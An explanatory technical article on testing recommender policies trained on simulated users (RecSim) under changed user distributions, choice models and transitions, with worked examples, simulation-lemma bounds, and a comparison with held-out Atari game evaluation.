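# Testing recommender policies when simulated users change between training and evaluation

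## The parts of a simulated recommender and what can be changed

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a large collection, such as videos, songs, news articles or products in a shop. Most recommenders predict what the person will click or enjoy right now, but researchers also try to train ones that plan over a whole visit. This training takes many trials, so they often run it on simulated users, which are small programs that respond to recommendations using rules written by hand or fitted to data. The recommender learns to do whatever earns reward under those rules, and it may do worse with users who follow other rules.

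*RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Google's toolkit for building recommender simulators, suggests checking a trained recommender by running it on simulated users who choose differently from those it was trained on. For example, suppose a video recommender shows three videos at a time. During training, every simulated user compares all three and picks one, and is more likely to pick a video they like better. The order of the videos doesn't affect the choice, so nothing in training teaches the recommender to put the best video on top. A researcher then stops the training and measures how much worse the recommender does with users who look at the videos one at a time from the top and often give up before the bottom.

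### Why recommenders train on simulated users

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For a recommender, an action is a slate, the set or ordered list of items it shows at one step. The reward is some measure of the user's response, such as a click or the minutes watched. A session runs from the first slate until the user leaves, and the return is the total reward over a session.

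A recommender needs to plan ahead when its recommendations change how users respond later. RecSim's tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) simulates this in a toy environment with items that range from "chocolate" to "kale". Chocolate draws more clicks and longer viewing, but it gradually lowers the user's satisfaction, and a less satisfied user watches less of everything. A myopic policy, which maximises the immediate response and ignores later effects, recommends chocolate until the session ends. A policy that maximises the return has to recommend a mix of items.

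Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, write the value of following a policy π from a user state s as

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

Here π(s) is the slate that the policy shows in state s, R is the expected reward from that slate, and P is the probability that the user is in state s′ afterwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count; with γ = 0 the policy is myopic. The policy can learn about users only through R and P, so training with a different R and P may change which policy is best.

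Logs of real behaviour are a poor source for R and P. They record how people responded to the slates they saw, but not how they would have responded to other slates or how a month of those other slates would have changed them. In *RecSim*, Google's announcement of the toolkit, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) give the example of MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings. Even with dates attached, it does not easily support predictions about a policy that differs much from the one in force when the data were collected, because it omits many of the factors that drove people's choices. Ie, Hsu and colleagues add that existing recommenders mostly optimise for immediate engagement, so their logs contain few of the slates that a long-sighted policy would show.

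Inverse propensity scoring corrects for the difference between the old policy and the new one by weighting each logged response by how much more often the new policy would have shown that item. Rohde, Bonner and colleagues (2018), in *RecoGym*, a simulator for online advertising, note that some of the weights become enormous when the two policies are far apart, and that capping them biases the estimate. The remaining option is to test an untrained policy on real people, which may give them poor recommendations. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, the successor to *RecSim*, point out that when the interface is new, there may be hardly any data on how users respond to it.

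A simulator can produce a response to any slate, as often as the researcher likes, without annoying real users. But the responses are only as good as the assumptions in the program, and Ie, Hsu and colleagues do not expect anyone to deploy the resulting policies in live systems. Newer simulators often use a large language model as the user, but their responses still depend on how the user is modeled. *SimRec* (2026) reports recommendation results that change with the choice of language model.

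### One step, in order

RecSim keeps the recommender separate from the simulated world. A session goes like this.

1. The simulator draws a user from the user distribution, the probability distribution over simulated users and their starting states. A user's state may include interests, satisfaction and a budget of time. Some of it is visible to the recommender and some is hidden.
2. The document model supplies a set of candidate items. These may be the same at every step or a fresh draw.
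3. The policy receives the candidates and the visible part of the user's state, and returns a slate.
4. The choice model receives the slate together with the user's full state, hidden part included, and draws a response. Choosing nothing is a possible response.
5. The transition model updates the user's state in the light of what the user consumed.
6. The recommender receives the response, and the loop returns to step 2 until the session ends.

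To draw a response, the program computes a probability for each possible response and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same user may respond differently to the same slate. RecSim NG's *Dealing With Uncertainty*, a later tutorial, calls a simulation plausible when the relative frequencies of its events resemble those in real data, but does not specify how to measure the resemblance.

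The environment that Ie, Jain and colleagues built has 20 topics, and a user's interest in each lies between −1 and 1. At every step, the policy picks a slate of 3 items from 10 candidates. Each user starts with 200 units of time. Watching an item uses 4 units, less a bonus that grows with the item's quality, and picking nothing from a slate uses half a unit. The session ends when the time runs out. Users can tell an item's topic before they choose but discover its quality only afterwards, so they may well pick badly, and a policy can lengthen their sessions by steering them towards better topics.

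Ie, Hsu and colleagues condense the whole procedure into one formula for the probability of a session. Leaving out the terms for a start-up slate, it reads

$$p(\text{session}) = \sum_{z_0,\dots,z_N} p(z_0)\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(D_t)\; p(A_t \mid D_t, H_{t-1})\; p(c_t \mid A_t, z_{t-1})\; p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, A_t, c_t)\; p(o_t \mid z_t).$$

At step t, D is the set of candidates, A the slate, c the user's choice, z the user's state and o what the recommender can observe of that state. H is the observable history so far. The sum runs over all the paths the user's state could have taken, because the recommender never observes the full state.

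The factor p(A | D, H) is the policy, and a test of the kind described above holds it fixed. Three of the other factors describe the user in ways that a test can change:

- p(z₀), the **user distribution**, says who turns up.
- p(c | A, z), the **choice model**, says how a user in a given state responds to a slate.
- p(z′ | z, A, c), the **transition model**, says how the state changes after a response.

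(A researcher could also change the candidates or what the recommender observes, but those are changes to the catalogue and to the instruments more than to the users.)

Because the factors are separate pieces of code, a researcher can swap one without changing the rest. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues give the example of comparing a screen interface with a voice interface on the same simulated population, by changing only the part that turns a user's choice into an observable response. But the effects of a swap spread beyond the factor that was swapped. Swapping the choice model changes which items users consume, so their interests drift differently even under an unchanged transition model. The history H also changes, and the fixed policy responds with slates that it rarely or never showed in training.

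The border between "who the users are" and "how they change" is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. In the chocolate-and-kale world a user's satisfaction depends on a running total x of exposure to kale, which moves after each item as

$$x_{t+1} = \beta x_t + 2\left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \text{noise},$$

where k is 1 for pure kale and 0 for pure chocolate, and β says how slowly the user forgets. The tutorial stores β inside the user's state. It could equally have written β into the transition model as a constant, and the authors say that they keep it in the state so that one can draw users with different values. A test on more forgetful users is then formally a change of user distribution, although what differs is how those users' satisfaction moves. Small edits matter as well. The code printed in the tutorial subtracts the middle term where the formula adds it, so anyone who copies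 the code gets users whom kale makes less satisfied.

### Two ways of choosing from a slate

The comparing user of the opening example follows a conditional choice model. Every item i on the slate has a score v(i), which depends on the user and the item, and choosing nothing has a score too. The user picks an item with probability equal to its share of the total:

$$P(i \mid A) = \frac{v(i)}{\sum_{j \in A} v(j)},$$

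where A includes the option of choosing nothing, which Ie, Jain and colleagues call the null item. The best-known special case is the multinomial logit, in which the score is the exponential of a utility, v(i) = e^{u(i)}. Economists and marketing researchers have used it for decades to model what people buy.

Suppose the slate holds a football clip with score 2, a cooking clip with score 1 and a news clip with score 1, and choosing nothing also scores 1. The scores sum to 5, so the user takes the football clip with probability 0.4 and each other option, including nothing, with probability 0.2. (In the logit version, the utilities would be about 0.69 for football and 0 for everything else.) The order of the slate doesn't affect these probabilities. If a fourth clip were added, the user would still take football twice as often as cooking, because the formula makes the ratio of their probabilities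 equal to the ratio of their scores.

The user who reads from the top follows a cascade model. In the standard version the user inspects the items in order and takes an inspected item with some probability φ, which rises with its appeal. Taking an item ends the inspection. The item in place k therefore gets chosen with probability

$$P(i_k \mid A) = \phi(i_k)\prod_{\ell<k}\bigl(1-\phi(i_\ell)\bigr),$$

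the chance that the user turns down everything above it and then accepts it. Ie, Jain and colleagues use a variant with falling attention in their experiments. The user inspects place j with probability β₀β^j, where β is now the rate at which attention decays (and has nothing to do with forgetting), and the probability of choosing the item there is

$$P(i_j \mid A) = \beta_0\,\beta^{\,j}\,q(i_j).$$

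They set β₀ = 1 and β = 0.65. For q, they use the item's probability under the conditional choice model, so that both kinds of user have the same tastes. This formula multiplies by the probability that the user looks at a position but, unlike the standard cascade, has no factor for the user having rejected the items above it.

The table shows the calculation for the three-clip slate under each model. Both φ and q are 0.4 for football and 0.2 for the other two clips, and the top position is j = 0.

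| Choice model | Order on the slate | Football | Cooking | News | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional choice | any | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard cascade | football, cooking, news | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Standard cascade | cooking, news, football | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Cascade with falling attention | football, cooking, news | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Cascade with falling attention | cooking, news, football | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

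When attention falls down the list, moving football from the top to the bottom makes the user less likely to pick it than cooking, even though football's score is twice as high. The move also raises the chance that the user picks nothing from 0.39 to 0.50. In the standard cascade, the order affects which item the user is likely to pick but not the chance of picking nothing.

The trained policy can pick the wrong items as well as put them in the wrong order. Ie, Jain and colleagues use similar scores, for another purpose, in an example where the high-scoring item is worth 0.8 to the recommender if the user takes it and the other two are worth 1 each. If the slate holds two clips and the session ends after one choice, the best slate for users who compare is cooking and news, and a well-trained policy shows it. Its expected reward is 2/3 (0.667), against 0.65 for football and either of the others.

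When that policy is run on users with falling attention, its choice of cooking and news brings in 0.55. This is no longer the best choice, but it is only 0.0125 below the 0.5625 that football on top with cooking below would bring in. Most of the fall from 0.667 would have happened whatever the recommender showed, because users who look at less also choose less.

### Running the trained policy on other users

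RecSim runs evaluation as a separate simulation from training, with newly drawn users and, if the researcher wants, new items. With the settings unchanged, this tests whether the policy has learned about the population in general or only about the individual users it was trained on. Ie, Hsu and colleagues write that researchers can also configure the evaluation to measure how robust a trained recommender is to "changes to user state distribution, transition functions, or choice models", which are the three user factors in the formula above. In their example, which opened this section, a policy is trained on data that assume one choice model and then evaluated on users who follow another. They report that in experiments by Ie, Jain and colleagues, long-sighted policies could still beat myopic ones after such a switch.

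They compare this separate evaluation to splitting Atari games into a training set and a test set, which guards against settings that work only on the games used to tune them. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built as autonomous agents, calls control over simulated behaviour critical for testing robustness to demographic or preference shifts. It mentions changing how fast a simulated user's memory decays as one way to make interests drift.

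Testers have to decide whether the policy keeps learning during evaluation. In step 6 of the loop the response goes back to the recommender, which uses it in training to revise the policy. If the policy is frozen during evaluation, the return reflects only what it learned in training. If it keeps learning, the average return also depends on how fast it adapts to the changed users, and how much each factor counts depends on the length of the run. A policy could do badly for its first thousand sessions, adapt, and finish with a respectable average. In the overview tutorial from RecSim (2019), the function that creates a recommender takes a flag for training or evaluation to control this, and separate runner programs carry out the two phases.

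A frozen policy can still respond to a user's clicks, because it takes the history H as an input and applies the same fixed rule to it. One of RecSim's case studies, in which users' interests are hidden and topic matters more than quality, shows how much this can help. Random recommendations drew clicks 14.97% of the time. A greedy rule that was given the choice model but treated everyone as the average user reached 17.56%. UCB1, a standard algorithm that counts shows and clicks for each topic and rates rarely shown topics optimistically, reached 25.17%.

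UCB1 is frozen if those counts return to zero with each new user, because they are then part of the history and the rule itself never changes. If the counts carry over from one user to the next, UCB1 is not frozen, because it learns about the new population during evaluation.

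## How to measure the loss, and what theory can say about its size

A frozen policy can have a lower average return on changed users than on the kind of users it was trained on. This might happen only because the changed users click less, whatever they are shown. To find out, a researcher has to train a second policy on the changed users and compare the two policies' returns on them.

### Three returns

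Let J₀ be the average return over sessions with the training users and J₁ the average return over sessions with the changed users. Let π₀ be the policy from training on the first group and π₁ the policy that the same training method produces on the second. Three returns matter:

- The **matched return**, J₀(π₀), is what the policy collects from the kind of users it learned from.
- The **transferred return**, J₁(π₀), is what the same frozen policy collects from the changed users.
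- The **retrained return**, J₁(π₁), is what the second policy collects from the changed users.

The raw drop is the matched return minus the transferred return. Adding and subtracting the retrained return splits it in two:

$$\underbrace{J_0(\pi_0)-J_1(\pi_0)}_{\text{raw drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{J_0(\pi_0)-J_1(\pi_1)}_{\text{matched minus retrained}} \;+\; \underbrace{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_0)}_{\text{avoidable loss}}.$$

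The first term on the right compares two policies, each evaluated on the users it was trained on, so it measures how much harder the changed users are to serve. The avoidable loss is the performance that training on the changed users would have recovered. Only this loss counts against the policy, and it can't be calculated from the raw drop alone.

The same problem arises in robotics when robots train in simulation. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and "performance gap" for the absolute difference between one policy's performance in the two. The performance gap is the absolute value of the raw drop, so it doesn't show whether the policy did better or worse in the real environment.

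### Same raw drop, different avoidable loss

In the two-clip example from the previous section, football has score 2 and is worth 0.8 to the recommender, cooking and news each have score 1 and are worth 1, and choosing nothing has score 1 and is worth 0. The policy trained on comparing users shows cooking with news, and its return falls from 0.667 to 0.550 on users with falling attention. The best slate for those users has football on top and cooking below, and returns 0.5625, compared with 0.510 for the same clips in the other order. The raw drop is therefore 0.117, and showing the best slate would avoid 0.0125 of it.

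Other changes in the users can produce the same raw drop. If the changed users ignore 17.5% of slates and otherwise compare the clips as before, every slate loses 17.5% of its return, so cooking with news is still the best slate and none of the drop is avoidable. If the users instead keep comparing clips but their tastes change, with football's score rising to 3.47 and the other two falling to 0.61, football with cooking brings in 0.667. The best slate brought in the same amount before the change, so all of the drop is avoidable.

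| Changed users | Matched | Transferred | Retrained | Raw drop | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore 17.5% of slates | 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Attention falls down the slate | 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.5625 | 0.117 | 0.0125 |
| Like football more, the rest less | 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The raw drop can be negative even when the policy makes avoidable mistakes. A policy trained on busy users, for whom choosing nothing scores 2, learns to show football with cooking, because this gives a return of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for cooking with news. On the original users, for whom choosing nothing scores 1, the same policy's return rises to 0.65. A tester who looked only at the raw drop would report a gain of 0.13, but a policy retrained on the original users would have a return of 0.667.

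The avoidable loss can also depend on details that training doesn't determine. If football is worth 0.85 instead of 0.8, the best slate for comparing users is football with cooking (0.675), in either order. Two training runs may well produce different orders and have identical matched returns. For users whose attention falls down the slate, the policy that puts football on top gets 0.5875 and has no avoidable loss, while the other gets 0.526 and has an avoidable loss of 0.061. Ie, Jain and colleagues suggest a simple precaution for interfaces where users scroll, which is to choose the slate as if order didn't matter and then put the highest-scoring items first.

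They constructed their item table to show that building a slate greedily, one item at a time, can miss the best slate. A greedy policy picks football first, because football alone scores 0.533 and cooking alone only 0.5, and then adds cooking. With users who compare items, this policy scores slightly lower than the optimal one (0.650 against 0.667). But with users whose attention falls, the greedy policy scores 0.5625 and the other 0.550, so the weaker optimiser does better, more or less by luck.

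### A bound on the raw drop

Before training anything, it would be useful to know how large these losses can get. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much a fixed policy's return can differ between two similar environments.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the lemma for an algorithm that builds a model of its environment from experience. Their version guarantees that returns computed in the model are within ε of the real ones if every transition probability is within α of its true value, with α of the order of (ε/(N T G))². Here N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return over those steps. This guarantee can't be used for a simulated user whose interests are continuous numbers, because N is then infinite. Later versions remove N by comparing whole probability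 distributions instead of individual probabilities.

The usual measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It equals the probability that has to move to turn one list into the other. In the two-clip example, a comparing user takes cooking, news or nothing with probability 1/3 each. With falling attention, the probabilities are 0.333, 0.217 and 0.45. The distance is therefore 0.117, all of which moves from news to nothing.

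To state the lemma for a change of choice model, suppose that:

- for every state and every slate, the choice probabilities of the two groups differ by at most δ in total variation;
- every reward lies between 0 and R;
- the reward and the user's next state depend on which item the user takes, in the same way for both groups.

The state here includes the history that the policy reads. Then for any policy, trained or not, and any starting state s,

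$$|V_0(s)-V_1(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\delta R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where V₀ and V₁ are the policy's values on the training users and the changed users, and γ is the discount factor.

The derivation is short. Ie, Jain and colleagues show that, when rewards and transitions depend only on the item taken, the value of a slate is the average of its items' values, weighted by the probability that the user takes each one:

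$$V_0(s)=\sum_{i\in A}P_0(i\mid s,A)\,Q_0(s,i), \qquad Q_0(s,i)=r(s,i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,i)\,V_0(s').$$

A is the slate that the policy shows in state s, and Q₀(s,i) is everything that follows if the user takes item i: the reward now, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The same equations hold for the changed users with subscript 1. Subtract one from the other, and add and subtract the mixed term ΣP₁Q₀:

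$$V_0(s)-V_1(s)=\sum_{i\in A}\bigl[P_0(i\mid s,A)-P_1(i\mid s,A)\bigr]Q_0(s,i)\;+\;\sum_{i\in A}P_1(i\mid s,A)\bigl[Q_0(s,i)-Q_1(s,i)\bigr].$$

The first sum is the effect of choosing differently once. No return can exceed R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ), so Q₀ lies between 0 and R/(1−γ). Moving a probability of δ between items whose values lie in that range changes their average value by at most δR/(1−γ).

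In the second sum the immediate rewards cancel, because they are the same for both groups. What remains is γ times an average of V₀ − V₁ over the possible next states. If Δ is the largest difference in any state, the second sum is at most γΔ. So

$$\Delta \le \frac{\delta R}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,$$

and moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the bound.

The bound δ/(1−γ)² agrees with the published form of the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the standard bound for rewards between 0 and 1 as ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²). ε_R is the largest error in expected reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as the sum of absolute differences without halving it. A change of δ in the choice probabilities can cause both errors at once, with ε_R = δ and ε_T = 2δ, and the two terms add up to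 δ/(1−γ)².

The other two user factors fit into the same argument. If the transition model also differs by up to τ in total variation, δ becomes δ + γτ. A difference in the user distribution needs a term of its own, and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) separates it out by splitting the difference in returns at the starting states. If the starting distributions differ by η, this term is at most ηR/(1−γ). It has one factor of 1/(1−γ) fewer because the simulator draws the user once per session, whereas a different way of choosing acts at every step. (If only the mix of user types changes, a researcher can even predict the transferred return by reweighting the returns for each type.)

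### From the raw drop to the avoidable loss

The lemma compares one policy on two groups of users, but the avoidable loss compares two policies on one group. To get from one to the other, Lobel and Parr, and also Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a university lecture, route the comparison through the training environment. In the notation used here,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_0)=\bigl[J_1(\pi_1)-J_0(\pi_1)\bigr]+\bigl[J_0(\pi_1)-J_0(\pi_0)\bigr]+\bigl[J_0(\pi_0)-J_1(\pi_0)\bigr].$$

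If π₀ is optimal for the training users, no policy beats it on them, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Each outer bracket compares one policy on two groups of users, so the lemma bounds it. The avoidable loss is therefore at most 2δR/(1−γ)².

Training rarely finds the optimal policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets for the best policy within a restricted class, which is closer to what a training method can find. If π₀ falls short of the best available policy on its own users by ξ, the bound grows by ξ.

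In the two-clip example with falling attention, the three brackets are −0.0875, −0.0167 and 0.1167, which add up to the avoidable loss of 0.0125. The largest change in choice probabilities on any slate is 0.175, which occurs when football is at the bottom, and γ is 0 because there is only one choice. The lemma therefore limits the raw drop to 0.175, which is reasonably close to the actual drop of 0.117, but it limits the avoidable loss only to 0.35, which is 28 times the actual loss.

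The bound is so high because it allows the change of users to help π₁ as much as it hurts π₀, whereas falling attention hurts both. If π₁ does no better on the changed users than on the original ones, the first bracket is zero or negative, and the avoidable loss can't exceed the raw drop (again assuming that π₀ was optimal in training). Anyone who has trained π₁ can check this condition without further training by running it on the original users.

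*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) assumes that, among the policies it considers, any policy that does at least as well as another in simulation also does at least as well in the real world. Under this condition, the best policy in simulation is also the best in the real world, so the avoidable loss is zero however large the raw drop is. Users who ignore 17.5% of slates satisfy the condition because they scale every return by the same factor. Falling attention violates it because it swaps the order of the two leading slates. For choosing a policy, ranking the policies correctly in simulation therefore matters more than predicting their returns accurately.

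### How much the bound rules out

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the lemma bounds the difference in return by 0.1R/0.01 = 10R. The largest possible return is R/(1−0.9), which is also 10R, so the bound adds no information. In general, the bound is uninformative once δ reaches 1−γ, or (1−γ)/2 for the doubled version that applies to the avoidable loss.

A change of choice model can easily be this large. On the three-clip slate of the previous section, with football at the bottom, falling attention raised the chance of choosing nothing from 0.20 to 0.50, a distance of 0.30. At that distance the bound is informative only if γ is below 0.7, and with γ = 0.7 the effective planning horizon is only about three steps. The work of Ie, Jain and colleagues uses no discounting, and their users' time budget allows about 50 items. Lobel and Parr also give a version of the standard bound for a fixed number of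 steps H, which for a change of choice model comes to δRH(H+1)/2. With 50 steps, this exceeds the largest possible return once δ reaches 0.04.

Part of this looseness comes from the derivation. The recursion lets a fresh δ of probability go astray at every step, as if everything that had gone astray earlier were available to go astray again. With δ = 0.1 this adds up to more than the whole distribution after ten steps. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after ten steps at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, is left. For a change of choice model, their bound simplifies to

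$$\frac{\delta R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.9, as a percentage of the largest possible return.

| δ | Raw drop, standard bound | Raw drop, Lobel and Parr | Avoidable loss, twice Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 34% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 53% | 105% |
| 0.30 | 300% | 81% | 162% |

The improved bound on the raw drop never exceeds 100%, but at δ = 0.1 it still allows the policy to lose about half of its return. The doubled bound on the avoidable loss still exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Lowering the bound on the raw drop would require further assumptions, because some users attain it. For example, training users might always watch what the policy shows, for a reward of R each time, while the changed users watch with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave permanently without watching. The policy's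 return then falls from 10R to 4.74R, which is exactly the loss that the formula allows. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state environment to prove that their bound is tight.

### Averaging over what the policy actually meets

Most changes in users cause a smaller loss than the bound allows. The bound uses the largest δ over all states and slates, even those the policy never reaches, and assumes that all displaced probability moves from the best possible future to the worst.

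Underneath the inequality there is an exact equation. Jamieson gives it in matrix form, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a version for sessions of fixed length by applying the value equation step after step. For a change of choice model, and with the same starting users, it reads

$$J_0(\pi)-J_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_1\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{i\in A_t}\bigl(P_0(i\mid s_t,A_t)-P_1(i\mid s_t,A_t)\bigr)\,Q_0(s_t,i)\Bigr],$$

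where E₁ is the average over sessions that the policy has with the changed users. The raw drop is thus a sum of one-step differences, each weighted by how often the policy meets that situation and by how much the items differ in long-term value. If users switch from cooking to news and both are worth the same, the choice probabilities may change a great deal and the return not at all. Gains at some steps can also cancel losses at others. The bound appears only when one replaces the average over visited states by the worst state.

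Some recent work keeps the average. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), on training dialogue systems against simulated users, measures the simulator's error at each turn over the conversations the policy actually has. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) likewise has an "expected version" of the lemma. Using the average can make the bound much tighter. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the choice probabilities differ by 0.1 in a tenth of the situations the policy meets, with situations weighted by the discount, and agree in the rest. The average difference is 0.01, so the bound on the raw drop is R, compared with 10R using the largest difference.

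However, the average error applies to only one policy. Another policy shows different slates and leads users into different states, where the simulator may be much less accurate. A small average error for π₀ therefore limits its raw drop but not its avoidable loss, because the first of the three brackets depends on the error in the states π₁ reaches. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to avoid training π₁. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to stop seeking a sharper analysis of the gap and to work on how simulators learn instead. For someone who already has two simulators and a frozen policy, the practical approach is to run the policy in both and measure its performance.

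### What to compare the policy with

The transferred return needs something to stand next to, and the choice of yardstick can change the verdict.

The easiest baseline to run is a policy that shows random slates. Jain and colleagues include one to indicate how much reward a recommender can collect without modelling the user. Comparing a policy with this baseline adjusts for users who respond less to everything. In the two-clip example, random slates in random order earn 0.656 from users who compare clips and 0.541 from users with falling attention. The frozen policy earns 0.667 and 0.550, so its lead over random is 1.7% in both cases. The comparison therefore shows no loss, even though the best slate for users with falling attention beats random by 4.0%.

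The apparent size of a gain also depends on the baseline. In Ie, Jain and colleagues' results, the random policy returned 159.2 per session, the myopic policy 166.3, and one of the long-sighted policies 173.8. That long-sighted policy returned 4.5% more than the myopic policy, but its gain over random was slightly more than twice the myopic policy's.

The natural way to test whether planning ahead still helps is to compare the long-sighted policy with a myopic one. If the worths of 0.8 and 1 include everything that follows from a click, the myopic policy is the one that maximises only the chance of a click. It shows football with cooking, which comparing users click on with probability 0.75, rather than cooking with news, where the probability is 0.667. Assuming it puts the more attractive clip on top, the long-sighted policy leads it by 0.017 on comparing users and trails it by 0.0125 when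 attention falls. However, such a lead can shrink either because the long-sighted policy got worse or because the myopic one happens to suit the new users, and it can persist even when retraining would have gained far more. The tester also has to say which users the myopic policy learned from, since training it on the changed users gives it an advantage unrelated to planning.

Measuring the avoidable loss requires a retrained policy, so the result depends on the training method. Suppose the method ignores the order of items in a slate. When it is retrained on users with falling attention, football with cooking would average 0.536 over the two orders, and cooking with news 0.550. The policy would keep showing cooking with news, and the measured avoidable loss would be zero, although a method that took order into account would have gained another 0.0125. An unlucky training run can even make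 the measured loss negative. It's therefore worth training several policies on each group of users and reporting how much they vary.

Comparing against a retrained policy also takes more evaluation sessions, because the avoidable loss can be much smaller than the raw drop. With independent sessions in the two-clip example, a raw drop of 0.117 is twice its standard error after about 140 sessions per group of users. An avoidable loss of 0.0125 takes about 10,600 sessions per policy to reach the same threshold. For comparison, Jain and colleagues evaluated each of their policies on 5,000 simulated users, though with much longer sessions. Running both policies on the same simulated users, with the same random draws where possible, usually reduces the number of sessions needed.

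## Held-out games in the Arcade Learning Environment

Ie, Hsu and colleagues proposed running a trained recommender on changed users, and compared this to splitting Atari games into a training set and a test set. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets learning programs play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A program receives the screen image and controls the joystick, and its reward is the change in the score. The split was designed to test learning methods, and it works quite differently from the recommender test in RecSim. Later experiments with Atari and other games are closer to the recommender test, because they run a trained player in a changed game.

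### Five games for tuning and fifty for testing

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) chose five games for tuning: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They built the test set from Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari games. They kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed, then drew 50 of these at random.

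The researchers compared five versions of SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. Each version received different inputs. One used the colours in each part of the screen, for example, while another, called DISCO, detected objects and tracked their positions and speeds. The researchers used the five tuning games to choose the learning rate, the amount of random exploration, the discount factor and the details of the inputs, then kept these settings for the test games. On each game, a new player trained for 5,000 episodes, then played another 500 without learning, and its score was the average over those 500. They ran 30 such trials per game.

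DISCO did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the test games. In Asterix, a tuning game, it scored 755, while the other versions scored between 860 and 987. In Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70, while the others scored between 304 and 3,365. DISCO's design and settings probably suited the five tuning games better than Atari games in general. A failure to carry skills over from Asterix can't explain the low Zaxxon score, because DISCO learned Zaxxon from scratch.

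Bellemare and colleagues call this "method overfitting" and cite *Protecting against evaluation overfitting in empirical reinforcement learning* (Whiteson and colleagues, 2011). According to *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), Whiteson and colleagues proposed training and testing on many environments drawn from a distribution, and tried this on three classic control problems.

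*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, can fail with its default settings even on simple environments. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, a little tuning took it from failure to very good performance. A method that looks better than its rivals on one benchmark may simply have been tuned more on that benchmark.

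### Testing a method or testing a policy

The Atari protocol and the recommender test both stop learning before scoring begins, but the Atari protocol scores each player on the game it has just learned. If environment 0 is a tuning game and environment 1 is a test game, the reported score is the retrained return J₁(π₁), from a method whose settings were chosen on environment 0. Unlike the recommender test, the Atari protocol never measures the transferred return J₁(π₀), which would be the Zaxxon score of a player trained on Asterix.

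Each test can therefore miss a problem that the other finds. Running a frozen policy on users with falling attention can show that the policy never learned to put the best items on top. The Atari protocol would miss this, because a new policy trained on those users could learn to do so.

A researcher might spend weeks adjusting a training method until it works on one simulator. The resulting policy may do well on changed users and so pass the frozen test. But the method may fail when someone else uses it to train a policy on another simulator, and the Atari protocol would reveal that failure. A method that fails this way would also produce a poor retrained policy to compare with the frozen one.

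RecSim's analogy is a good argument for separating tuning from testing, but the two tests measure different things. A recommender test modelled on the Atari one would need a collection of user models. The researcher would tune the method on a few of them, such as one whose users make comparisons, one whose users lose attention and one whose users change interests quickly. They would then fix all the settings, train a new policy on each remaining user model with the same amount of training, and score it without further learning.

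Returns from different user models aren't directly comparable, so each model would need its own baselines. Bellemare and colleagues ran simple players on every game, including one that acted at random and one that repeated a single action. Their learning methods beat these baselines in 40 of the 55 games. A recommender test could use random and myopic policies as baselines. The policies trained on the held-out user models could also provide the retrained returns for a frozen-policy test, so running both tests would take little more computation than running one.

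The independence of the Atari games would be harder to reproduce with simulated users. Other people made the games to entertain players, so nobody could have shaped them to suit a particular learning method. A researcher who writes both the recommender and its simulated users could shape the users to suit the recommender.

### Memorised games

The Atari console has no source of randomness, so the same joystick movements always produce the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows how a program can exploit this. Its algorithm, the Brute, records the sequences of actions it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random changes in search of a better one. In Space Invaders it scored 1,432, more than twice DQN's 673.

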